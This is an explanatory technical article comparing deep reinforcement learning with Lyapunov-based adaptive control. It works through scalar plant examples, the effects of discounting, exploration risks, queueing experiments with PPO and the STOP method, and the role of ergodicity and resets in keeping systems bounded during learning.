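# Deep Reinforcement Learning, Lyapunov-Based Adaptive Control and Boundedness During Learning

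## Feedback, learning and what it means to stay bounded

Adaptive control and reinforcement learning both control systems whose behaviour the designer does not fully know, and both use measurements to change the controller. Adaptive control comes from control engineering, and for a large class of systems its practitioners can prove that everything stays within finite bounds while the controller is still adjusting. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) traces this line of work back seven decades. Reinforcement learning comes mostly from artificial intelligence. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. With deep neural networks, it has reached superhuman play in Atari games and Go and can race drones, but it comes with no comparable proof. That matters for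 physical machines, because a few seconds of bad control early in learning can wreck them.

### A plant that runs away

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. It may be an aircraft, a reactor or a set of queues at a server. The plant's state, x, is the list of numbers that (together with the inputs still to come) determines what it does next, and the control input, u, is whatever the controller can set. The smallest plant that shows the difficulty has a single number for its state:

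x' = 3x + u

Here x' is the rate at which x changes per second. Loosely, x is the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm, with zero for upright. If the hand stays still, u = 0 and x(t) = x(0)e^(3t). Since e³ is about 20, any error grows about twentyfold each second. A tilt of 0.01 becomes 0.2 after one second, 4 after two and 81 after three. This plant is open-loop unstable, which means its state grows without limit when no control acts on it.

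A policy, or feedback controller, is a rule that turns the current state into an input. The plant and its policy, with measurements fed back into the input, form the closed loop. Under the policy u = −5x, the closed loop obeys x' = 3x − 5x = −2x, and the error shrinks to about 14% of its size each second. The policy u = −kx returns the state to zero for every gain k above 3 and lets it diverge for every k below 3. A designer who knows the plant's coefficient of 3 can therefore choose a gain immediately, and learning is used when that coefficient is unknown.

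### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning translates directly into control terms. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) equates the agent with the controller, the policy with the feedback law, and the reward with a negative cost. Time usually runs in steps. If the agent measures x ten times a second and holds its input constant between measurements, the plant becomes x_{k+1} = 1.35x_k + 0.117u_k. At each step the agent observes the state, applies an input and receives a reward. The designer is free to choose the reward, and for the broom −x² would work because it is highest when the broom stands upright.

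The return is the sum of all later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from each starting state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from applying a particular input now and following the policy afterwards.

Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. In policy-gradient methods, the policy has adjustable parameters θ (for the broom, perhaps only the gain k), and each update moves θ a small step in the direction that seems to raise the return. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the agent can estimate this direction from recorded states, inputs and rewards, without a model of the plant. Value-based methods instead learn the Q-function and pick the input with the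 highest Q-value. Actor-critic methods keep both a policy and a value estimate, and use the value estimate to steady the policy updates.

The agent can learn only if it sometimes takes actions that its current policy would not choose. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action with some small probability ε. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The trained agent succeeds, but during training its performance is erratic and at times gets worse, partly because of the random actions. In the scalar plant, an agent exploring with the wrong sign, u = +5x, turns the closed loop into x' = 8x, which multiplies the error by almost three thousand in a second.

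"Deep" refers to how the agent stores what it has learned. A table is enough for a handful of states and actions. But a tilt can take a continuum of values, so the agent needs a function that covers them all. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a many-layered neural network whose weights are the parameters θ. The network can represent policies that nobody would write by hand.

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise return, but a high return does not guarantee stability. Buşoniu and colleagues describe a philosophical difference here, with artificial intelligence researchers looking almost exclusively at performance on a chosen reward while control engineers organise their objectives around stability.

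### Bounded, stable, ultimately bounded

In ordinary speech "stable" covers several properties that come apart even on a plant with one state.

A solution is bounded if there is some number B such that |x(t)| ≤ B from the start onwards. In *Note on the boundedness and the ultimate boundedness of solutions of x'=F(t,x)*, Taro Yoshizawa (1955) let B differ between solutions, and called the solutions uniformly bounded when B depends only on how far from zero they start, not on the starting time. The policy u = −3x gives x' = 0, so the broom stays at whatever tilt it had. Its tilt is bounded, although the policy does not bring it upright.

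Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a property of an equilibrium, a state where the system stays if it starts there. Zero is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0. The lecture notes *Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024) describe this as a challenge and an answer, in which one side names a tolerance, however small, and the other must name a range of starting points that keeps the state within it. The frozen broom is stable because δ = ε always works. Zero is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every solution that starts near enough also tends to zero. Zero is therefore asymptotically stable under u = −5x but not under u = −3x.

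Convergence alone is not enough, because it does not limit how far the state strays first. Yoshizawa constructed a two-dimensional system in which every solution tends to zero, yet solutions that start at the same distance from zero can move arbitrarily far away before they return. For a machine with walls around it, that excursion matters most, because the machine could hit a wall.

Uniform ultimate boundedness (UUB) requires the state to eventually stay within a bounded region, even if it never converges. In the global form, there is a number b such that for every initial bound a there is a time T for which |x(t₀)| ≤ a implies |x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T. A larger a may require a longer T, but b stays the same, and T does not depend on t₀. The frozen broom does not meet this definition, because a state that starts at 100 stays at 100. Neither does a frictionless pendulum making small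 swings, x'' = −x, which is Yoshizawa's example of solutions that are uniformly bounded but not ultimately bounded.

Now add a gust of wind that pushes back and forth with strength 4, and keep the policy u = −5x:

x' = −2x + 4 sin t

Zero is no longer an equilibrium, so its stability is not even in question. Following the steps that Schuster takes for a similar equation, one finds, starting the clock at zero,

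|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)|x(0)| + 2(1 − e^(−2t)).

The first term decays to zero and the second rises towards 2. From a start at 10, the state is within 3 after about 1.04 seconds and stays there, but it keeps swinging by about 1.8 to each side for as long as the wind blows. This is boundedness without convergence, which is generally the best possible result when a disturbance or a modelling error persists.

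A system can also be ultimately bounded around an unstable equilibrium. The policy u = −2x − x³ gives x' = x − x³. Small tilts grow, so zero is unstable, yet every solution that starts elsewhere converges to +1 or −1. This example fits Yoshizawa's description of stability as a problem "in the small" and boundedness as one "in the large".

| Policy and conditions | Closed loop | Bounded from every start | Zero stable | Zero asymptotically stable | UUB |
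|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | x' = 3x | no | no | no | no |
| u = −3x | x' = 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| u = −5x | x' = −2x | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| u = −5x, with wind | x' = −2x + 4 sin t | yes | not an equilibrium | not an equilibrium | yes, any b above 2 |
| u = −2x − x³ | x' = x − x³ | yes | no | no | yes, any b above 1 |

Systems with random noise need another definition of boundedness. Suppose the sampled plant under u = −5x receives an independent Gaussian kick w_k of variance 1 at every step, which gives roughly x_{k+1} = 0.77x_k + w_k. A Gaussian variable has no largest value, so the state eventually exceeds any fixed bound. Meyn and Tweedie (1992), in *Stability of Markovian Processes I*, note that random systems of this sort usually converge in distribution, while individual paths keep moving. They call a system bounded in probability if, for each starting state and each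 ε > 0, there is a compact set (on a line, a finite closed interval will do) that contains the state with probability at least 1 − ε in the long run. For the noisy broom and ε = 0.01, the interval from −4.1 to 4.1 is enough. Without control, the spread grows at every step and no interval works. The guarantee covers each late moment only separately, so the noisy broom will keep making occasional excursions beyond 4.1 forever.

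### Energy that cannot rise

Solving the equation to check these properties works for the simplest plants and few others. Lyapunov's method checks them without solving the equation. For example, we can tell without calculating its path that a ball released from rest inside a bowl will never climb above its starting height, because friction drains its energy. A Lyapunov function V generalises the ball's energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases along a trajectory.

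For the scalar plant, V = x²/2 will do. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule, then from substituting the plant, then from substituting the policy u = −5x:

V' = x·x'

V' = x(3x + u) = 3x² + xu

V' = 3x² − 5x² = −2x²

V' is negative everywhere except at zero. Schuster proves that an equilibrium is stable if V' ≤ 0 and asymptotically stable if V' < 0 everywhere away from it. Because V also grows without limit as |x| does, the state converges to zero from every starting point. V can't exceed its initial value, so x(t)²/2 ≤ x(0)²/2, and therefore |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|. With u = 0, the same calculation gives V' = 3x², so V increases whenever x isn't zero.

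With the wind, V' = −2x² + 4x sin t, which is at most −2|x|(|x| − 2). V therefore falls whenever |x| is greater than 2, so the state enters the band |x| ≤ 2 and cannot leave, though V may rise and fall inside it. This is the same ultimate bound as before, found this time without solving the equation, and most boundedness proofs for learning controllers have the same structure. With noise, the condition applies to averages. For the noisy broom, the expected change of V in one step is about −0.2x² + 0.5, which is negative once |x| exceeds roughly 1.6.

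The method's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a V does not prove that the system is unstable. There is also no general recipe for finding a V. But the method can work with partial knowledge of the plant. If the plant is x' = ax + u with a unknown, the policy u = −kx and the function V = x²/2 give V' = (a − k)x². The gain k = 5 is therefore safe for every a below 5, without learning its exact value.

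### The learning transient

So far each policy has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that a learner starts with gain k = 0, raises it by one unit per second, and stops at k = 5. Any test of the final policy, u = −5x, will show that it is asymptotically stable. But for the first three seconds the gain is too small to stop the error from growing, and the error reaches e^4.5, or about 90, times its initial value. If the learner raises the gain half as fast, the error peaks at about 8,100 times its initial value.

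Joshi and Chowdhary (2019), in *Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control*, use the term "learning transient" for the period when the controller is still changing and may act badly. They write that deep reinforcement learning typically does not guarantee stability, or even boundedness, during this period, whereas much of the work in adaptive control has gone into providing those guarantees.

People often confuse three questions: whether the final policy is stable, whether the system stays bounded while the policy is still changing, and whether the state stays within a given limit, such as the width of a road. From here on, we discuss the second. Enforcing limits on the state requires further tools, such as barrier functions, because a bound can be finite and still lie well beyond the edge of the road.

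A stable final policy does not guarantee bounded behaviour during learning, and this problem is not limited to the scalar learner. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, studied servers that must choose which queue of waiting jobs to serve. They call a policy stable if its long-run average cost, here the total queue length, is finite. By this definition, an optimal policy is stable whenever a finite average is possible. Yet deep reinforcement learning agents trained online to minimise queue length, with no resets, often drifted into states with very long queues. Existing guarantees for reinforcement learning tend to apply to the final policy. Annaswamy and colleagues describe policies trained offline in simulation, with nearly unlimited trials, and some of these policies come with proofs of local stability. Those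 proofs do not cover a policy that is still changing on the real plant.

Even if every intermediate policy is stable on its own, changing from one to the next during learning could in principle make the plant's state grow without bound. Schuster gives an example of a two-dimensional linear system whose coefficients vary with time. If the coefficients are frozen at any instant, the resulting system is asymptotically stable, and its eigenvalues are the same at every instant. But when the coefficients vary, some solutions grow like e^(0.5t), about 150-fold in ten seconds.

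A single Lyapunov function that works for the whole succession rules this out. For the scalar plant, V = x²/2 works as long as the gain k never drops below 3, because then V' = (3 − k)x² is never positive, however k varies. If that threshold is unknown, there is no guarantee that the learner will keep its gain above it. An engineer also wants to know the size of the bound before switching on a real machine. The learner that peaked at ninety times its initial error was bounded, but the size of the peak depended on how fast it learned. Adaptive control seeks a bound that can be known beforehand by including the controller's parameter errors in V alongside the state, then choosing the adaptive law, the rule by which the parameters change, so that the combined V cannot grow.

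## Why deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee boundedness

Deep reinforcement learning has no counterpart to that combined V. A tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues compares ten families of learning-based control and lists representative closed-loop guarantees for each. For example, fitting a linear model to recorded data can lead to robust stability, and tuning a conventional controller preserves the guarantees of its structure. The tutorial lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent builds no model of the plant.

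Deep reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantee of boundedness, meaning that nothing in the algorithm itself ensures it. A guarantee may still come from elsewhere, such as the plant, and many learners stay bounded without one. Four facts support this claim. The agent maximises an average, it tries actions whose effects it does not know, its value estimates are poor early in training and far from its data, and no term in its update rule prevents the state from growing. There is a serious objection to each, and answering the objections shows which extra assumptions would restore a bound.

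### An average over many runs

The expected return averages over noise and over the agent's own random choices. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every run. In 99 runs out of 100, policy B has a cost of 1. In the remaining run, the plant's state diverges until someone stops it, and the cost is 500. B's average cost is 5.99, so an agent that minimises expected cost chooses B.

The same trade-off can occur across plants. Designers often train one policy on many variants of a plant, hoping it will work on all of them. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) shows that a locally optimal policy can be unstable on some variants if this raises the average return over the rest. In one of its cases, a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, oscillates and drifts.

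But with a strict enough cost, a bound on the average does imply a probabilistic bound on individual trajectories. If each step costs x² and the expected total without discounting is C, the probability that |x| ever exceeds M is at most C/M², because no single x² can be larger than the sum. With C = 1, the chance that |x| ever passes 100 is at most one in 10,000. University of Twente's *A Course on Optimal Control* shows that the choice of cost also matters for optimal policies. If the cost contains only u², the best input is zero, even for an unstable plant such as x' = x + u. If it also contains the full squared state, the optimal policy necessarily stabilises the plant. On this view, instability is a sign of a badly chosen reward.

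I think this argument is mostly right about the end of learning, but it doesn't help with the beginning. The inequality is useful only for a policy whose C is already small, and C may be infinite for the policies an agent passes through while learning. The inequality also needs an undiscounted sum. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that this sum can be infinite for every policy if a cost persists forever, as it does under constant wind or noise. Discounting is the usual way to make the sum finite, but with a discounted total C, the bound at step t weakens to C/(γ^t M²), which is about 23,000 times weaker at γ = 0.99 and t = 1,000.

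### An optimal policy under which the state diverges

Discounting can do more than weaken an inequality, because it can make an unstable policy optimal. Take a plant with one state,

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t),

and charge q x² + r u² at each step, discounted by γ. Under the policy u = −kx the state is multiplied at every step by the closed-loop factor f = a − bk. The cost at step t is therefore proportional to (γf²)^t, and the total is finite whenever |f| < 1/√γ. Stability requires |f| < 1. For γ = 0.99 the first limit is about 1.005, so the state can grow by almost half a percent per step forever at a finite cost.

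Let a = 1.004, b = 1, γ = 0.99, q = 0.000001 and r = 1. This growth factor is roughly that of the balanced broom sampled 750 times a second. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give the general formulas for the optimal policy, which for b = r = 1 reduce to

P = q + γa²P/(1 + γP)

k = γaP/(1 + γP)

where P x(0)² is the lowest achievable cost. The positive solution is P ≈ 0.000406. The optimal gain is then k ≈ 0.0004, and the closed-loop factor is about 1.0036. The state doubles every 193 steps. At 750 steps a second, it grows about fifteenfold each second, against twentyfold with no control at all.

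The calculation uses the exact plant, so it involves no estimation error. The optimal policy lets the state diverge because most of the harm comes so late that discounting almost erases it. From x(0) = 1, the discounted cost is 0.00041 under the optimal policy and 0.00048 with no control. A gain of 0.004, just enough to stop the growth, gives a discounted cost of 0.0017, about four times the optimum.

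A larger state weight or a discount factor nearer to 1 removes the effect:

| State weight q | Discount γ | Optimal gain | Closed-loop factor | State after 1,000 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.0004 | 1.0036 | 36 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0023 | 1.0017 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0090 | 0.9950 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.39 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.9959 | 0.016 |

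At γ = 0.99, the changeover occurs at q ≈ 0.000024. For b = r = 1 and a above 1, the threshold is (a − 1)(1 − γa)/γ, and once γa reaches 1, any positive q is enough. A designer who knows a can therefore use this formula to rule the problem out, but here a is unknown and the agent has to learn it.

Discounting can make the optimal closed loop unstable even when the plant is stable and the state weights are not negligible. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with state weights 2 and 3 and input weight 5. Its plant matrix is triangular with −0.97 and 0.97 on the diagonal, so the plant is stable without control, but the optimal controller destabilises it for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. These discount factors are far below those normally used.

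The same paper explains the failure in Lyapunov terms. The optimal cost is a Lyapunov function for a different system whose state shrinks by an extra factor of √γ at every step, so it need not decrease along the trajectories of the real system.

*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a weaker kind of stability for nonlinear plants. Under assumptions on the plant and the cost, for any bounded set of initial states and any small target region, the optimal inputs bring the state from that set into that region if γ is close enough to 1. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterpart for random systems, where the state keeps returning to the region.

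*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the 1/√γ condition. Its algorithm starts with γ so small that the zero policy has a finite cost, improves the policy by policy gradients, and then raises γ a little. For linear systems, each improved policy still has a finite cost at the next discount factor, so the algorithm can repeat these steps until γ reaches 1 and the policy stabilises the system. However, most of the intermediate policies need only satisfy the looser condition |f| < 1/√γ, so the real plant may well diverge under them. The method is a good way to find a stable policy, but it provides little assurance about how the plant behaves during learning.

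Another response is to drop discounting. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* for maximising the average reward per step in tasks that never end. This removes this failure but does not change the other three facts.

### Actions with unknown effects

On an unstable plant, a single bad exploratory action can have irreversible effects. Suppose the plant is x' = 3x + u and the control input is limited to |u| ≤ 1. Once |x| exceeds 1/3, even the largest input cannot stop |x| from growing. If the agent drives the state past that point while exploring, no later learning will bring it back.

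Exploration can be less risky than this. An agent can add small random inputs to a policy that already stabilises the plant. Like the wind in the earlier example, these inputs leave the state bounded. The agent can also choose only among policies that all keep the error bounded, as in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), or train in a simulator, where a crash only requires a restart.

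All of these work, but each needs something that plain reinforcement learning does not assume: a stabilising policy, a model good enough to define the safe class, or the simulator. Without such knowledge, the guaranteed bound on the state can be very large. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) studies a learner that chooses among N candidate controllers, some of which may destabilise the plant. Its bound on the state contains a transient term that grows exponentially in N log(N/δ), where δ is a permitted probability of failure. The paper cites earlier work by Chen and Hazan showing that a penalty for testing unstable controllers is unavoidable. It also describes its own bound as highly conservative, because the worst case assumes that the learner applies every destabilising controller in a row, while the actual selection rule heavily favours the right one.

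A learner can explore unstable controllers and still have a finite bound. But the theorem applies to a method designed for this purpose, with a list of candidates and a test for instability. The bound may also be far too large to be useful.

### Value estimates before there is data

Q-learning, the standard value-based method, shows how an agent can be wrong about actions it has barely tried. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, write its update as

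Q(x,u) ← Q(x,u) + α[r + γ max Q(x',u') − Q(x,u)]

where x' is here the next state, the maximum runs over the next input u', and α is the learning rate. The target on the right contains the agent's own estimate of what comes next, so an error in one estimate feeds into others.

Suppose the reward is −x², all estimates start at zero and α = 0.1. At x = 1, the agent happens to push in the right direction. It receives a reward of −1, and its estimate for that push falls to −0.1. The estimate for the wrong push, which it has never tried, is still zero, so the wrong push now looks better. The agent will correct this ranking after enough visits to the same state. But on an unstable plant, the wrong push moves the system to a different state, where the agent's estimates are based on no more experience.

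The convergence proof for Q-learning shows that its errors shrink, but *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof assumes a finite set of states. A finite set is bounded, so the proof already assumes that the plant's state stays bounded. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) observes that results on how quickly such methods learn typically measure the discounted sum of rewards and do not address the stability of the closed loop.

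Getting close to the optimal policy does not guarantee boundedness either. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) considers a problem whose exact optimal policy makes the origin asymptotically stable. The neural networks of an actor-critic agent only approximate that policy and its value function, and the agent's actual policy in general loses the stability property. A small error in a stable loop is often harmless, but the agent has no bound on the error in regions it has not visited.

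### No term that forbids growth

In a policy-gradient method, the state affects an update only through the data the agent has collected, mainly the rewards. The update includes no condition like V' ≤ 0, which would rule out a policy change that lets the energy rise.

A reward that contains −x² can also discourage growth in x, because growth lowers the return, but the gradient corrects the policy only after the growth has occurred. PPO, for example, collects a batch of steps before each update. How much this delay matters depends on the plant. With a batch of 200 steps at ten steps a second, the error of the uncontrolled broom would grow by a factor of about 10²⁶ before the first update. On a slow or naturally stable plant, the same delay may be harmless.

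PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, but this does not guarantee boundedness because even a small policy change can destabilize the system. For example, lowering the broom's gain from 3.1 to 2.9 changes the policy only slightly but turns decay into growth.

### Queues without resets

Pavse and colleagues tested much of this at once in reset-free queueing experiments. They started each agent from a random policy and trained it with average-reward PPO, so discounting cannot explain the results.

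In their simplest network, one server picks one of two queues at each step. A new job joins queue 1 with probability 0.2 and queue 2 with probability 0.1. Service succeeds with probability 0.3 in queue 1 and 0.8 in queue 2. To keep up, the server must spend 67% of its steps (0.2/0.3) on queue 1 and 12.5% (0.1/0.8) on queue 2. That leaves about a fifth of its steps free, so the task is feasible. The one clearly destabilising action is to serve an empty queue while jobs wait in the other.

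The main comparison covered six networks, with 20 trials each. Three were versions of this network, two of them with connections that fail at random, and the other three had a second server that could take some jobs. Plain PPO was unstable in every experiment. In a closer analysis of 10 trials on the simplest network, about 40% of PPO's actions served an empty queue. The server must do useful work in 79% of its steps to keep up, but it did so in only about 60%, so the backlog had to grow.

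Pavse and colleagues give two causes. One is poor credit assignment: the agent cannot tell which actions led to which costs. The server may pick the right queue but fail to complete the job before a new one arrives, so a good action seems to have made things worse. Serving an empty queue may change nothing and so look harmless. At the start of training, the agent estimated that serving an empty queue was only 0.09 worse than the average action, on a normalised scale.

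The other cause is extrapolation. Once the queues start to grow, the network has to evaluate states far from its training data, such as a queue of 10,000 jobs when it was trained on queues of about 10. Neural networks are unreliable at this, and bad estimates lead to bad actions, which make the queues grow further.

Their repair, called STOP (for stability and optimality), addresses each cause separately. For credit assignment, they add the change in a Lyapunov-like function ℓ to the cost of every step:

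new cost = queue length + ℓ(next state) − ℓ(current state)

For a single queue of 100 jobs, with ℓ equal to the square of the queue's length, the original cost is 101 if a step adds a job and 99 if it removes one, a difference of 2. The added term is +201 when a job is added and −199 when one is removed, which raises the difference to 402. With this change, the normalised estimate for serving an empty queue rose from 0.09 to 0.25 at the start of training.

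The added terms cancel in a long average, because each step's ℓ(next state) is the following step's ℓ(current state). Only the last value of ℓ divided by the number of steps remains, and it goes to zero unless ℓ grows in proportion to time. Pavse and colleagues use this to prove that, under mild conditions, the new cost has the same optimal policies as the old one.

To help the network extrapolate, each queue length is compressed before it enters the network. A logarithmic version replaces a length n with ln(n + 1), so 10 becomes 2.4 and 10,000 becomes 9.2.

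STOP produced stable agents in most of the networks. In the simplest one, the total queue length was at most 20 with probability 0.95 after 100,000 steps, a range plain PPO never reached. In four of the six networks, STOP beat or closely matched MaxWeight, a strong scheduling rule that knows part of the system's dynamics. Compression alone did not stabilise the agent, but performance was much worse without it. The results were also sensitive to the choice of ℓ. Moderate powers such as the cube did best under high load, while very high powers made the cost too noisy.

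STOP could fail under very high load, and every algorithm, including MaxWeight, was unstable in one of the networks with a second server. This is consistent with the theory, since Pavse and colleagues proved that the new cost preserves the optimum but not that an agent trained on it will stay bounded while it learns. The evidence for boundedness is experimental and comes from one algorithm on a family of very noisy tasks, so the failure rate of plain PPO here should not be read as a rate for deep reinforcement learning in general.

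Ayesta and colleagues have since proved that a simpler learner can fail in the same kind of system. They study tabular Q-learning, where experience in one state changes only the table entries for that state. All states start with the same entries, so the agent behaves the same way on its first visit to each. If this default behaviour lengthens the queues on average, the agent keeps arriving in new states and never uses what it learned in the old ones. For a range of default behaviours, they prove that the queue lengths are transient, meaning they may leave a bounded region and never return.

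One of the paper's examples shows that exploration can destabilise a system even when each available action would keep it stable if used all the time. Two queues each receive one job a minute. The server completes 1.1 jobs a minute when both queues are busy and 12 a minute when one is empty. (I chose these numbers to meet the paper's conditions.) Always giving priority to queue 1 is stable, because queue 1 is often empty and the server then clears queue 2 quickly. Always giving priority to queue 2 is stable for the same reason. An agent that picks at random serves each queue at an average of only 0.55 jobs a minute while both are busy, so both queues grow and the server rarely reaches its faster rate.

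They also simulated 1,000 runs of a load-balancing task in which one fixed policy keeps the queues short. Under Q-learning the queues grew, even with shrinking learning rates or with the total number of jobs as the cost, neither of which the theorem covers. The simulations are weaker evidence than the theorem because they used γ = 0.1, which gives very little weight to future costs. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, because they generalise between states. Whether that helps depends on how well they generalise, and they generalised badly in the experiments by Pavse and colleagues.

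*Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) shows that a system of many queues can be stable while each queue learns which server to use. The queues use algorithms with a no-regret guarantee, meaning that their average performance approaches that of a suitable benchmark. The system is stable if the servers have enough spare capacity, by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest arrival rate of any single queue. With λ = 0.1, that is about 11% extra. This result depends on both the no-regret guarantee and the spare capacity, and a deep reinforcement learner does not come with a no-regret guarantee.

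### Limited inputs on a stable plant

Sometimes the plant provides the whole guarantee. Suppose it is x' = −2x + u and the actuator cannot deliver more than |u| ≤ U. The calculation for the broom in the wind gives

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)|x(0)| + U/2

for every possible input signal. The network may have random weights, explore with the wrong sign or never learn anything, and the bound still holds. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general property, input-to-state stability: the state stays within a decaying term that depends on the start plus a term that depends on the largest disturbance. Treating the learner's input as the disturbance gives the result. On such a plant, the missing guarantee matters only if the bound is too large to be acceptable. A plant with weak damping, such as x' = −0.01x + u, can still drift as far as 100U.

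Both conditions are necessary. A limited input is not enough if the plant is unstable, as the broom with a weak hand showed, and even the state of x' = u grows without bound under a constant nonzero input. A stable plant is not enough either if the input can grow with the state. In the two-dimensional example of de Brusse and colleagues, the optimal feedback destabilised a stable plant.

Engineers can create these conditions when the plant lacks them. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) first stabilises the plant with a conventional Lyapunov-based controller, then adds a reinforcement learner's output, which it assumes is bounded. The tracking errors are uniformly ultimately bounded, with a radius proportional to the bound on the learner's error. The paper attributes the stability to the conventional controller. Proofs for learning controllers sometimes rely less visibly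 on the plant's own stability. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026), the conditions for a key stability result include a plant that is strongly stable without control.

Pavse and colleagues note that popular simulated robotics tasks have bounded states, such as joint angles within fixed limits. An agent's success on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that it would keep an open-loop unstable plant bounded, because the benchmark state cannot drift arbitrarily far however badly the agent acts. Their own traffic simulator also bounds the queues, by capping each lane at about 100 cars, yet plain PPO still did poorly.

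## The ergodicity assumption and the role of resets

The queueing agents could not start over once the queues had grown. Most deep reinforcement learning avoids that situation by starting over constantly. Joshi and Chowdhary criticize this practice, writing that deep reinforcement learning often makes an "ergodicity assumption", which requires a nonzero probability that the state returns to the origin. In practice, they say, people enforce this condition by resetting the simulation after a failure, but real systems can't be reset this way.

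In the literature, "ergodicity" refers to several properties. Whether the criticism is fair and how it relates to boundedness depend on which property is meant.

### Ergodic, recurrent, communicating, resettable

A process is ergodic when the average over time along one run equals the average over many runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route 80. But a single robot that always takes the direct route lasts about 100 trips, so its average over all time is zero.

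Recurrence depends on the policy. A state is recurrent if the process is certain to return to it, and positive recurrent if the average return time is also finite. When states form a continuum, a bounded region replaces the single state. A nonzero probability of return is a much weaker condition. Suppose that, under a poor policy, a queue gains a job with probability 0.3 at each step and loses one with probability 0.2. From a length of n, the chance that it ever empties is (0.2/0.3)^n, which is 67% for one job and 1.7% for ten. The chance is never zero, yet the queue grows by about one job every ten steps and eventually leaves any bounded range for good.

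Whether a process is communicating depends only on the plant and the available inputs. Pavse and colleagues use the usual definition: for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second in a finite number of steps with nonzero probability. The learner need not know that policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call essentially this property "ergodic". Baumann and colleagues quote a much stricter textbook definition of ergodicity, which requires a single recurrent set of states under every fixed policy.

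A system is resettable if someone or something outside the control loop, such as a technician or a simulator, can put it back in a starting state.

A crashed drone, a neglected queue and a robot arm whose cube has fallen on the floor show how far these properties diverge:

| Property | Crashed drone | Neglected queue | Arm with a fallen cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to return to its start under the current policy (recurrent) | no | no | no |
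| Some policy leads back (communicating) | no | yes | no |
| Long-run averages agree (ergodic) | yes, at the value of a wreck | no finite average exists | yes, at the value of a lost cube |
| Someone can reset it | with repairs or a spare | only by discarding jobs | yes, by hand |
| State stays bounded | yes | no | yes |

At the hundredth flight, a fleet of drones still has a positive average reward, while each drone's own average over all time is zero. This violates the strict definition of ergodicity, which requires the two averages to be equal at every step. Baumann and colleagues also define an asymptotic version, which requires them to be equal only in the long run. If every drone eventually crashes, both averages tend to the reward of a crashed drone, so the fleet is ergodic in the asymptotic sense.

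Of the three examples, only the queue has an unbounded state, but a policy can still bring it back. The drone and the cube have bounded states, but no policy can recover them. A bounded state therefore doesn't guarantee recovery, nor does recovery require one, and an engineer generally wants both.

### What the assumption buys

In average-reward theory, these conditions are usually explicit. Pavse and colleagues assume a communicating process because the lowest achievable average cost then doesn't depend on the starting state. Without that assumption, an early accident could raise the lowest average cost still achievable.

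The assumption also makes exploration simple. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that an algorithm can favour states it has rarely visited, because it can eventually undo any mistake. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies on ergodicity to recover from policies that move between states very slowly, although recovery makes learning much slower. It also notes that ergodicity is not needed to minimise regret, the reward lost by not acting optimally from the start.

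*Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gluzman, 2022) notes that PPO and similar algorithms were designed for finite, episodic, discounted problems, whereas queueing networks have infinitely many states, unbounded costs and no natural end. Gluzman extends the theory to such networks, explicitly treating positive recurrence and a quantitative form of ergodicity, and starts PPO from a randomised policy designed for them.

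None of these properties bounds the state. The broom with an unlimited actuator is communicating, because some input can take it from any tilt to any other, but an agent that pushes the wrong way still makes it fall. Even an ergodic loop under a fixed policy can have arbitrarily large excursions. The noisy broom x_{k+1} = 0.77x_k + w_k typically strays about 1.6 from upright. If the coefficient is 0.999 instead, the process is still ergodic but typically strays about 22.

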